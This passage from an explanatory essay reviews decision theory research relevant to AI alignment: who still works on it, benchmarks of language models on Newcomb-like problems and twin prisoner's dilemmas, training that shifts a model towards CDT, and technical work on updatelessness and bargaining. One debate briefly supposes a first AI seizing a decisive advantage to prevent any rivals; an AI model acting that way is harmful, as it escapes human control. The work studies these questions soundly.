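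The sample is small and uneven, and a person's entry in a review does not show how they divide their time. Carlsmith, for example, had never been a full-time decision theorist. Still, the sample suggests that researchers moving to other kinds of safety research mattered as much to the decline as the closure of one team. Only some of those who continued doing theory were still working directly on how an agent should choose.

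### The people and meetings in 2026

Arb Research's 2025 edition is the most complete starting point for the people still working on these questions, and more recent papers and plans fill in some of the gaps. Few of them describe their main subject as decision theory:

| Name of the work | People and institutions | Connection with decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and tiling | Demski, Eisenstat and Payor; Altair and others at Dovetail | Updatelessness, trust between agents, and the nature of agency |
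| Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szücs | Choice when every available hypothesis may be wrong |
| Universal AI | Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter; Meulemans and others at Google | Agents that belong to the world they predict |
| Cooperative AI and multi-agent theory | Conitzer, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Andrew Critch; Duclaux and colleagues | Similar agents, and programs that read each other's code |
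| Safe Pareto improvements | DiGiovanni at the Center on Long-Term Risk; Oesterheld and Sauerberg | Bargaining and commitment |

The table lists 17 people, but this is not a staff estimate, because it leaves out some of their colleagues, many of the 17 also work on other subjects, and some of the programmes overlap. If the field includes only updatelessness, logical counterfactuals and the choice between CDT, EDT and FDT, Demski is the only person in the table whose main work clearly fits. The field is larger, and has a stable base in academic computer science, if it also includes cooperation between similar agents.

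Whether the work shrank therefore depends on what counts as decision theory research. MIRI's own programme lost its institutional home and most of its paid positions, but research on games between AI agents, which covers some of the same questions, had no comparable loss.

Fellowships and seminars now do part of what MIRI once did to bring new people into the subject. In 2018, MIRI and CFAR ran a two-and-a-half-week summer programme on AI alignment. It had more than 170 applicants for 30 places, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before, and participants wrote up new results at the end. Altair has since run a fellowship at Dovetail. AFFINE's seminar and, to a small extent, the Center on Long-Term Risk's summer fellowship also bring people in.

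Some newcomers therefore still seem to be interested, but they have fewer places to go afterwards. The largest agent foundations group in the 2025 staff count had half as many people as MIRI's former team.

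## Whether decision theory must be settled before powerful AI is built

The decline matters most if people have to settle decision theory before anybody builds powerful AI. If AI systems learn to make decisions well during training, or can finish the research themselves, the world lost little when MIRI closed its team. For years, theorists had no capable systems to test their guesses on, but researchers have recently been able to try the old puzzles on language models.

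### Language models on Newcomb-like problems

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of test questions in 2024 that they now call DTBench. Its 537 multiple-choice questions are about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of them are capability questions with objectively correct answers, typically about what CDT or EDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer. Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right.

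Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better scores on the capability questions also tended to agree with EDT on the attitude questions. This was not only because weaker models misunderstood individual scenarios and so failed to express an equally strong leaning towards EDT. When the researchers grouped questions by scenario and allowed for how well a model understood each one, its general ability still predicted how often it agreed with EDT.

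Newer models show the same trend as those of 2024. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 capability questions right. Anthropic found the link between capability and EDT again when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 includes another decision theory evaluation, which replicated the finding, according to the DTBench team.

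A later analysis found a correlation of 0.8 between models' capability and how much they favoured evidential decision theory (EDT) across all the models tested, with 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. But the release dates of Anthropic's flagship models predicted their attitudes just as well as their capability did. Newer models are more capable, but they also learn from different text by different methods, so the correlation cannot show which change moved them towards EDT. One suggestion is that Anthropic trains its models on more writing from LessWrong, where most people favour one-boxing, and that other companies then train theirs on Claude's answers. The trend is therefore weak evidence that intelligence alone leads to a particular decision theory.

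### What the answers measure

A model that gives EDT's answers on these questions need not follow EDT. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT when asked directly. He passed on a rough test from Yudkowsky, who noted that an FDT agent takes one box, like an EDT agent, but smokes in the lesion problem, like a CDT agent. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports this pattern from an informal test of the leading models. ("Thirder" refers to their answer to a separate probability puzzle.) Its author called the test simply an exploration, and defenders of EDT would add that a sophisticated EDT agent smokes too.

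One of the makers of DTBench replied to Mowshowitz that EDT and FDT agree on nearly all of its questions, so the trend could equally well be a trend towards FDT. The exceptions are a few cases like counterfactual mugging. Emery Cooper, who checked the answers to the whole set, then looked at where Opus 4.7 had not fully agreed with EDT. Leaving aside questions that also test something else, there were 17:

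- In 13, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so the model departed from both.
- In two, an updateless theory disagrees with ordinary EDT.
- One was unclear, and one mentioned EDT by name.

If Opus 4.7 were really following FDT, most of its departures from EDT should have been in cases where FDT and EDT differ. Cooper's count suggests that most were lapses towards CDT instead.

Cooper left out another 16 answers because the questions were about more than decision theory. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, but somebody who favours EDT might also think a warning unnecessary.

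The wording of a question can also change the answer. In one informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes when given the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, but took one box when the tester also told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Its first answer may have reported what experts think. A written answer is therefore evidence of what a model will write in that context, and researchers need other experiments to find out how it will act.

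### Choices in a game

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its partner was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Most of the models began to cooperate as the similarity score rose. Six never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed its partner even at 100%. Its reasoning was typical of CDT, since it treated the partner as a separate decision-maker it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 fitted neither theory. It cooperated in 70% of its choices at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero as the score rose further.

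Kundu and colleagues also worked out what a consistent player would do. Suppose both players start out intending to betray, and one of them considers cooperating. She expects her partner to make the same switch with probability *b*, and otherwise to go on betraying. If mutual cooperation is worth 2 points, mutual betrayal 1, and cooperating with a betrayer 0, the comparison is:

- Switching to cooperation: *b* × 2 + (1 − *b*) × 0 = 2*b*
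- Continuing to betray: 1

She should switch if *b* is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for the game they used, so the six models were somewhat more cautious than this rule requires. The models' written reasoning appealed mostly to their own payoff and much less often to the players' joint welfare, so they were not simply being kind.

The same experiments give reasons to doubt that the models reason well about similarity. Kundu and colleagues told the models in one version that the score came from comparing the two players' answers to questions, and in another that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Matching coin tosses are no evidence about what a partner will decide, so an EDT agent should ignore them. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that the random scores were meaningless. When a random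 score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of its choices and Gemma in about 67%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the random scores as a reason to cooperate.

These choices are better evidence about behaviour than answers to a questionnaire. But the models received a short description of the game they were in and of how similar their partner was. A deployed AI system will usually have to detect for itself that it is dealing with a copy.

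### Training towards CDT

A model's decision theory can also change as a side effect of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, faced prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.) The model lost one point by cooperating and gave its copy two, so each gained one point if both cooperated and nothing if both betrayed.

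They collected 16 answers to each problem and scored every answer by how well it would do, on average, against the other 15. Then they reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate:

- A cooperating answer pays one point and meets seven cooperators among the other 15, so it scores −1 + 2 × 7/15 ≈ −0.07.
- A betraying answer pays nothing and meets eight cooperators, so it scores 2 × 8/15 ≈ 1.07.
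- The average for the group is 0.5.

The training rewards betrayal whatever the mix of answers, even though the group's average score falls as more of them betray. Each answer scores 1 if all 16 cooperate and 0 if all 16 betray.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, it switched from EDT's answer to CDT's on 24 questions and the other way on only two. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 tries. A reader who favours FDT remarked that even FDT should probably recommend betrayal in this set-up. If so, the training rewarded the right act for that game, but it still shifted the model towards CDT in general.

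The experimenters chose a very simple set-up in which the effect would be easy to produce. They thought companies were very unlikely to train their models on games like these, and they had no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in more realistic training. They also thought developers might easily override the effect by training for the attitudes they wanted.

The result still complicates the argument that nobody has to choose a decision theory for a trained network. A developer who scores copies against one another may favour CDT without meaning to. She may be able to correct this, but first she has to decide which attitude she wants the model to have. That requires a justified opinion about what the model should do when it meets copies of itself, but not a complete decision theory.

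### The ultimatum game

If developers get the decision theory wrong, a sufficiently capable AI might be able to correct it. Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen argued about this on Facebook in 2018. Cohen shared most of MIRI's views, but he thought it more than 99% likely that things would go well if people built an aligned superintelligence that followed CDT. He wanted researchers to move from decision theory to problems he thought developers could not avoid, such as how to give an AI goals about the world outside it.

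Yudkowsky replied with a version of the ultimatum game. One agent proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, neither gets anything. The proposer follows CDT. The responder follows a "logical decision theory", Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes FDT and UDT, and predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The proposer's options are then:

- Offer $9.99: the responder accepts, and the proposer keeps $0.01.
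- Offer $5: the responder refuses, and the proposer gets nothing.

So the CDT agent offers $9.99. The obvious remedy is for it to build a successor that never offers more than half. Yudkowsky argued that it would not do so, for the following reasons:

1. The responder can simulate how the CDT agent will design its successor. It resolves to refuse anything below $9.99 from whatever agent comes out of that process.
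2. The CDT agent predicts this resolve. It sees no way for its design to influence a resolve that the design does not physically cause, so it treats the resolve as a fixed fact.
3. Given that fact, a tough successor would earn nothing and a compliant one would earn a cent.
4. The CDT agent therefore builds the compliant successor, and this is why the resolve pays off for the responder.

At the second step, an agent following FDT would instead treat the responder's simulation as another instance of its own decision. It would expect a tough design to make the resolve unprofitable, so it would stay tough.

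Yudkowsky held that the CDT agent's successor, which he called "Son-of-CDT", would still see only physical consequences as within its control, as would its own successors. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that a rewritten CDT agent remains open to blackmail by somebody with a copy of its original code. In the ultimatum game, its descendants share this weakness. In another 2018 comment, Yudkowsky compared decision theories to utility functions, because agents that start with different ones can still differ after improving themselves.

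### Cohen's replies

Cohen first asked whether the CDT agent could replace itself with something that nobody could exploit, long before any other advanced AI appeared. Yudkowsky said no, because the agent would predict that a future rival would ignore the attempt.

Cohen then argued that "Son-of-CDT" had no clear definition. It cannot mean every agent created after the first CDT agent, because some person has surely followed CDT already, so every future AI would count. He asked whether an AI that follows logical decision theory would deserve only a cent if its human creator had a CDT ancestor. If the rival would treat some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent has a reason to build that kind. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT was a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and was as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen still thought the successor "could be literally anything",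 depending on which rivals the CDT agent expected to meet.

Linda Linsefors, another participant, asked how the rival would know the successor's history. If the successor could hide its origin, or leave the rival uncertain about it, the rival would not know whom to exploit.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that every descendant of a CDT agent is exploitable. The responder gains from its resolve only if the CDT agent predicts that resolve and gives way. If the CDT agent expects a rival that judges agents by their present code, or that cannot trace their ancestry, the best successor by CDT's own standards may be one that does not give way. Yudkowsky's example shows how a CDT agent could become trapped, but whether this would happen depends on what the agent believes about other agents that may not exist yet. Neither man offered a formal model that could settle the question.

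Cohen's last reply, which did not depend on the definition, was that an unlimited first AI would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building a serious challenger, so it would face no rivals. He added that even a limited first AI would count as a complete success only if it could prevent challengers. He admitted that resting his case on this would be "a good deal of capitulation", since it leaves open what happens when a CDT agent does meet a rival.

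It also brings the two positions closer together, since Yudkowsky had already allowed for a CDT agent in a first, limited task. He considered CDT unsuitable for a later, much more ambitious system meant to carry out humanity's wishes as a whole. If the first system prevents a catastrophe and gives people time to think, they could settle decision theory afterwards. If a single unlimited system decides everything, its mistakes about decision theory may be permanent, though in Cohen's view they would be harmless.

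Cohen's argument covers only rivals the first AI could stop. An AI might also reason about distant civilisations it will never meet, and some theorists think the two could cooperate with or threaten each other by predicting what the other will choose. A CDT agent would miss any gains from such cooperation, because its choice has no causal effect on the other side. How much this matters depends on whether such dealings ever happen, and nobody has evidence about that.

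### Whether intelligent agents would agree

In the 2026 forum discussion of MIRI's early priorities, Eli Tyre asked why its founders had thought they needed the right decision theory from the start. The founders had expected the first powerful AI to improve itself repeatedly and replace most of its flawed parts. Tyre saw no reason it could not also notice that its decision theory made it exploitable and replace that too.

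One participant answered that decision theories may be more like values than beliefs about facts. Intelligent agents with enough evidence should agree about the mass of the Moon, but there is no similar reason to expect them to want the same things. He thought that a CDT agent and an EDT agent would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agent. He proposed making AI systems "decision-theoretically corrigible", meaning that they avoid acts that rely on decision theories people might reject after reflection, and help people solve the problem. He had no opinion on whether this was more promising than the same strategy for values.

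Another participant thought this extremely unlikely. He asked whether greater intelligence would really not lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. The answer depended on whether an agent's commitment could affect the copy. A CDT agent that expects to be copied tomorrow will commit today to cooperating, because the commitment will cause both copies to cooperate. It has no such reason to cooperate with a copy that already exists beyond the reach of its signals. An EDT agent might cooperate with either kind of copy.

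The sceptic accepted that convergence would be incomplete, but he compared it to learning from evidence. People who start with different probabilities usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, although no evidence will persuade someone who initially gave the truth a probability of zero. He guessed that all actual minds would fall into one class that converges, but said that he was not confident and that the question was unstudied.

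The experiments on language models give each side some support. The correlation between capability and EDT fits the view that intelligent systems converge on one decision theory, while the change in Kimi is easier to explain if a system's decision theory depends on how developers train it. But both sides are arguing about agents that can examine their own reasoning at length and then rewrite themselves, and no experiment has yet tested such agents.

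### Dai's case for leaving it to AI

Wei Dai partly agreed with Tyre. Ideally, he wanted the first powerful AI to solve decision theory "by doing good philosophy", and he was not sure why MIRI had not taken a similar position. He had suggested something close to this in 2019, because he thought any decision theory that people devise might have a flaw that other agents can exploit. He preferred to use a superhuman amount of computing power to look for better theories rather than to act on one, at least until the philosophical work supported a change.

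Dai distinguished philosophical reasoning from reasoning within the AI's current decision theory, and this matters for the ultimatum game. A CDT agent that judges possible successors by their causal consequences is still applying CDT, so it may never escape the trap in that game. A philosopher can ask whether causal consequences are the right standard. Some people have given up CDT after asking this, and an AI might too if its developers have not built the standard into it too firmly.

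Yudkowsky had rejected the idea in 2012. He thought it improbable that anybody could build a program to answer a philosophical question without knowing how to answer it themselves, and he considered the approach certainly very unreliable. Philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because they are well-defined calculations too long for a human. Somebody who had that procedure could probably find the answer without much computing power.

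When Yudkowsky wrote this, he was imagining developers who understood the program they were writing. The developers of a language model do not write a procedure for doing philosophy, yet the model can produce philosophical arguments, some of them good. This weakens his claim that such a program is improbable, but does little to answer his worry about reliability, because people who cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution.

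Dai shares that worry, and regards an AI that does philosophy badly as a serious risk. He is less concerned that it would settle on CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as spending too long simulating another agent, which gives that agent a reason to commit to a bargain in its own favour. This danger of commitment races makes delegation harder to schedule, because an AI could make the mistake before it had worked out the theory needed to avoid it. Developers who want to delegate decision theory may therefore have to solve a small part of it first, namely what an AI should avoid thinking about or committing to until it knows more.

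### Using decision theory to predict AI

Some participants thought people needed decision theory now for a more practical reason, to forecast what AI systems will do. One said that whenever he imagined being as confused as economists are about CDT, he made bad predictions about how an AI's many copies would coordinate. The reply was that forecasters only need to know which theories an AI might follow and what each recommends, not a new theory that works in extreme cases. The first participant answered that mathematicians study extreme cases because they are often easier than ordinary ones, and that nobody understands the ordinary cases any better.

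The game experiments mostly support the view that existing theories are enough for forecasts about today's systems. Kundu and colleagues saw both the betrayal that CDT predicts and the cooperation that EDT predicts, but they had to run the experiment to find out which models would betray and which would cooperate. They could not have predicted from a better theory of ideal choice that Claude Haiku 4.5 would cooperate less as its partner became more similar.

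Even the participant who relied on decision theory in his forecasts was no longer working on it. He thought MIRI had been right to invest in it fifteen years earlier, when its problems might have turned out to be fairly easy. The problems had proved harder than that, and he did not expect more thought to produce a quick breakthrough.

### What AI can already do for the research

An AI that took over decision theory would have to prove theorems and judge whether they are about the right thing. In 2026, language models were already helping with proofs in neighbouring research. Kundu and colleagues developed many of the theoretical results in their appendix with a language model's help, then checked the proofs themselves. This works because a competent person can verify a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, and software can do some of the checking.

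An AI that is good at proofs would help with several open problems in decision theory, including tiling and cooperation between programs. But its success at proofs is much weaker evidence that it could help define logical counterfactuals. It could propose a definition and prove that an agent using it takes the $10 bill instead of the $5 bill. The proof would not show that the definition captures what would follow if the agent's program had a different output.

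Cooper and colleagues created their index to measure this other kind of ability, which they call conceptual reasoning. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and at Anthropic. Their point of departure is that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify by experiment or proof. The index combines three tests:

| Test | Weight | What a model has to do | Estimated best possible score |
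|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rate arguments against a position, and match the ratings of human experts | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Give logically consistent probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answer the 407 capability questions | About 100 |

Random guessing scores 0 on the index, and the best possible score is about 91 because the human ratings are noisy. The highest-scoring model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, reached 73.6. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the LMCA test's limit in about a year.

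The near-perfect scores on DTBench show that models can identify what existing theories recommend, but not that they could invent a better theory. The LMCA test is closer to philosophical work because the model has to judge whether an objection is good. It covers decision theory among other subjects, and the best models still fall well short of the experts. For now, the test measures only how well models judge arguments, although the researchers hope to add a measure of how well models produce them.

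Rapid progress on these tests would strengthen the case for delegation, but much depends on timing. Cooper and colleagues think that whether people deal with AI's risks in time may depend largely on how early AI can do this kind of work relative to when it gains dangerous abilities. If AI becomes good at judging arguments first, the remaining problems of decision theory could be left until then. Otherwise, developers will have to rely on whatever people have worked out by the time the dangerous abilities arrive.

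Delegation still needs people who can recognise a good argument in decision theory. The LMCA test contains 1,461 arguments, and Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of them.

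## What the remaining researchers have found

Most of the theory since 2019 starts from the fact that no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out that the dominant theories of rational choice ignore this limit and assume that an agent does every relevant calculation before it decides. UDT relies heavily on that assumption, because which policy looked best at the start depends on how long the agent had already been thinking.

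### Updateless agents built from logical inductors

Logical inductors seemed to offer a way to drop the assumption, because they assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they calculate longer. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a forum post from before 2019, describes two ways agents built from them go wrong. In one, a predictor gives a large reward to an agent if it predicts the agent will take $5 instead of $10. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every time and misses the reward.

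The other resembles counterfactual mugging, with a calculation in place of the coin. The agent knows a mathematical fact, a bit that is either 0 or 1, and a much more powerful predictor happens not to know it. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and the predictor is reliable. Before anyone knows the bit, the policies are worth:

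- Taking $5 if the bit is 0 and $10 if it is 1: 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $1,010 = $507.50
- Always taking $10: $10

An agent that has already worked out that the bit is 0 sees only that $10 is more than $5, so it takes the $10.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a partial remedy. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, uses the inductor's beliefs to choose a policy for responding to whatever it learns later, and then runs the inductor for longer. This deals with several of the standard problems, but somebody still has to decide how long the agent should think before it commits to a policy. According to the post, the method is unlikely to lead to the insights that a real solution would.

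In 2023, Soto and Demski tried a more principled approach, adding further rationality conditions to logical induction until they could define an updateless agent. Demski and colleagues later wrote that the resulting version of UDT was "not a very good one" and that the work had not led to a tiling theorem.

One obstacle was the agent's starting point. A logical inductor that has barely begun to calculate can believe almost anything, so there is little reason to honour the commitments it would have made. Demski wants an agent that sticks to its early judgement only when it has something to gain by doing so. He illustrates this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. The coin is biased, but every bias is equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Suppose they suggest that the coin lands heads 95% of the time. What the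 agent should do depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

- If Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses.
- If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the coin counts as fair, and the agent pays whatever it saw.

A UDT agent that starts with sensible probabilities handles both versions correctly. It acts as if it had learned from the tosses when Omega takes them into account, and ignores them when Omega does not. Nobody has shown how to make an agent treat its own calculations in the same way.

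The second obstacle is size. A policy has to cover everything the agent might come to know, and for a thinking agent that includes every state its beliefs might reach. At any moment, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to a finite list of sentences. A sentence that describes the whole list is longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor has no probability for such a state. Sam Eisenstat devised a modified inductor that extends its probabilities to these longer sentences in an orderly way, but he has not published it. Demski and his colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that such an extension and a few further conditions would be enough for a usable version of UDT.

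### The trade-off between commitment and learning

Soto became more pessimistic about the goal after the project. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he argued that better mathematics will not remove the difficulty, because it is a permanent feature of bargaining between agents that learn.

He asks the reader to imagine a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that has not worked out the digit would gain, on average, by committing to pay. If it works out the digit first, it loses that gain, because it will then care only about the case that turns out to be real. So it has a reason not to work out the digit. But mathematical knowledge is also useful, and the agent generally can't foresee all the situations in which it will need it. If it knew that the digit would only ever matter as a question on a television quiz,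 it could plan to work it out on the show and forget it afterwards.

The same trade-off causes commitment races. A driver in the game of chicken might plan to go straight only if her opponent is going to swerve. This plan guarantees that she never crashes, but it also lets her opponent make her swerve by going straight.

Soto argues that an agent cannot protect itself from exploitation by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so other agents could still exploit it. If the decision did not depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be updateless again.

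Yudkowsky disputed this picture of UDT in the comments, replying that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn a fact without acting on it in a way its earlier self would have regretted. The only exception he allowed was a "perverse" agent that punishes others for knowing things, and such an agent should lose by doing so. Soto accepted the first point and said he had exaggerated in describing updateless agents as scared of information. He thought the real problem was deciding in advance which facts an agent's actions should depend on. That decision rests on the agent's starting beliefs, and two agents with different ones may choose policies that end in conflict.

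This reply meets most of Yudkowsky's objection. They still disagree about whether very intelligent agents would find a way to coordinate despite different starting beliefs. Yudkowsky expects them to. Soto grants that a superintelligence would easily do many things that look impossible to people, but he thinks coordination gets harder as agents get smarter, because they would find better ways to cheat as well as to cooperate. Similarly, any strong Go program can beat a human, but it can't easily beat a copy of itself. He put the chance that most superintelligences will converge on the same, high degree of updatelessness and so coordinate easily at below 50%, though this was a judgement rather than a calculation.

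One commenter proposed that agents update on calculations but not on observations. An agent that followed this rule would never have a reason to think less, so there would be much less reason for commitment races, and it could still pay in an ordinary counterfactual mugging. It would do badly when the mugging depended on a digit of pi, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare and was willing to accept the loss. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated. He also doubted that other agents would give up the advantages of ignoring logic just because this one had. The commenter then asked for a realistic bargaining case in which an agent does better by ignoring its calculations, but Soto had no time to supply one in that exchange. Until somebody does, the proposal looks like a reasonable compromise, though it gives up one of the things UDT was supposed to provide.

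Others have looked for conditions under which the trade-off is mild. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, had unpublished results suggesting that good updateless policies are not very hard to compute, as long as the world contains few facts that an agent would be worse off learning. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth of his ten planned posts on a revised UDT, discusses when an agent should defer to its earlier self and when it should leave a decision to its later self. Appel wrote that he was still confused about this, though less than before.

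### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Appel designed their infra-Bayesian theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong, which is likely in a world that contains other agents. Such an agent may hold a set of probability distributions instead of settling on one. It rates each policy by its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest rating.

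Suppose the agent thinks the chance of a red ball is between 30% and 60%. A ticket that pays $10 on red is worth at least $3 to it, and a ticket that pays $10 on any other colour is worth at least $4. The agent therefore prefers a certain $3.50 to the first ticket but not to the second. The agent can use this kind of hypothesis even if it will never know how the balls are chosen.

Planning for the worst case also gives the theory a way to handle predictors. The agent considers both possible predictions in Newcomb's problem, and Kosoy and Appel add an imaginary rule that it receives an infinite reward if it ever proves the predictor wrong. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

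| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is always the one in which the prediction is right, so the agent takes one box without needing a logical counterfactual. It also keeps track of the payoffs in situations that did not occur, so it continues to follow the policy it chose at the start. Much of what Dai wanted from UDT therefore follows from a theory of learning.

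Kosoy has extended the theory to agents that are part of the physical world and uncertain about which computations are running in it. In her 2023 reply to Dai's list, she used this extension to answer the items about selfish values, identical observers and human beings. On selfishness, she compared a person whose copies would each put themselves first to someone who always prefers a small pleasure today to a larger one tomorrow, since both disagree with other versions of themselves. This may describe human psychology accurately, but she thought a rational agent would settle the disagreement by bargaining with itself.

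An agent that follows the extended theory can never consider it bad for one more computation to run, so it cannot regard any experience as worse than no experience. Kosoy called this a much more serious problem for anyone who wants the theory to describe human values. She saw several possible responses, including changing the mathematics and accepting the result, and her answers to three of Dai's problems depended on which response is right. Her theory gives a definite rule for how an agent should act when it cannot tell which of several identical observers it is, but she described the resulting behaviour as "quite bizarre".

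### Haggling

Kosoy felt closest to a solution on the 2TDT-1CDT puzzle, in which a lone CDT agent does better than two UDT agents. She proposed that infra-Bayesian agents could reach agreements by "haggling":

1. Each agent begins by trying to get its best possible payoff in the game.
2. If it fails, it gradually lowers its demand.
3. As soon as some group of agents can guarantee all its members what they are asking for, the members fix their strategies.
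4. The remaining agents go on lowering their demands until another group forms among them.

The three-agent prisoner's dilemma shows how this would work. An agent expects 5 if it betrays two cooperators and 3 if all three cooperate. Two agents that cooperate while the third betrays them expect 1.5 each. If all three start by demanding 5 and lower their demands at the same speed, they reach 3 together and can guarantee it by cooperating. If the third agent instead holds out for 5, the other two keep lowering their demands until they reach 1.5 each, which they can guarantee by cooperating, whatever the third does. They settle on cooperating, and the third betrays them and gets 5.

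A CDT agent in Dai's puzzle could change its decision theory without losing anything. It could become a stubborn haggler, keep betraying the other two, and still get 5. Kosoy did not consider it a flaw that different hagglers reach different outcomes. No theory can do best against every opponent. In a game of chicken, for example, any sensible driver gives way to an opponent that will never swerve.

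She had first claimed that hagglers always reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. When Dai asked for the details, she found while writing her reply that some of her thinking had been confused and that the claim was not always true. She apologised for being "overeager to share something half-baked". She had not yet found the natural conditions that make a learning agent haggle. She knew some examples of agents that do, but her theory's usual guarantee of good performance did not ensure it. She also could not say what happens when a haggler plays chicken against a CDT agent.

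Dai found Kosoy's account of the puzzle plausible if the mathematics worked out. His main doubt was about how an agent should choose the starting beliefs that determine how quickly it makes concessions. He would find it pretty unsatisfying if the choice were arbitrary. Kosoy replied that the choice is clearly subjective, and that agents with different starting beliefs do well in different universes. To align an AI, she said, it would be enough to learn the user's beliefs and combine them with some natural measure of simplicity. She expected any reasonable measure to give similar results.

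Dai's doubt matters more when every agent can choose how stubborn to be. Each wants to be the more stubborn one, and Kosoy acknowledged that this choice resembles the game of chicken again. By her analysis, two identical hagglers would both give way, which is better than a crash, but agents designed by different people may not be identical. Haggling gives a CDT agent a reason to change in the original puzzle, or at least removes its reason not to. Agents would still race to commit, however, through their choice of starting beliefs.

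### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what would follow from an act the agent does not take. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many simple programs, called hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis names an option and the reward it should bring, which they call its promise. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

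- In the long run, its rewards are on average at least as high as its estimates.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent tests it again and again by taking the option it names. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises.

"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" shows how to build an agent that makes decisions by holding an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis receives an allowance of imaginary money and bids the reward it predicts. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that keeps overestimating its rewards runs out of money, while an accurate one can keep bidding.

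The agent might repeatedly choose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some remote digit of pi is a seven, with no time to calculate the digits. A hypothesis that promises 50 cents from the bet will win a few auctions and lose its money. The agent learns that the bet is worth about 10 cents and takes the 20. The digits are fixed, so an agent that could do every calculation would not need a probability here.

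The same rule prevents the mistake in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent takes $5 because it has proved that taking $10 would bring nothing. A hypothesis that predicts $10 for taking the larger bill would force the agent to test it, and the prediction would prove correct. In a Newcomb's problem repeated many times with a 99% reliable predictor, the hypothesis that recommends one box can correctly predict an average payoff of $990,000, so the agent learns to take one box.

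The theory is precise and comes with proofs, so it is among the firmest results since 2019. It is less useful for decisions that an agent faces only once. An agent can't learn what to do in MacAskill's bomb problem by taking the left box several times, because the bomb inside would kill it. An agent that is asked to pay after losing a counterfactual mugging would learn to refuse, because paying costs money and brings in nothing afterwards. For games between several such agents, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem", similar to those already known for repeated games. It shows that many different outcomes can be stable, provided each player gets more than it could secure alone. The agents may therefore learn to cooperate, but they may also settle on other outcomes.

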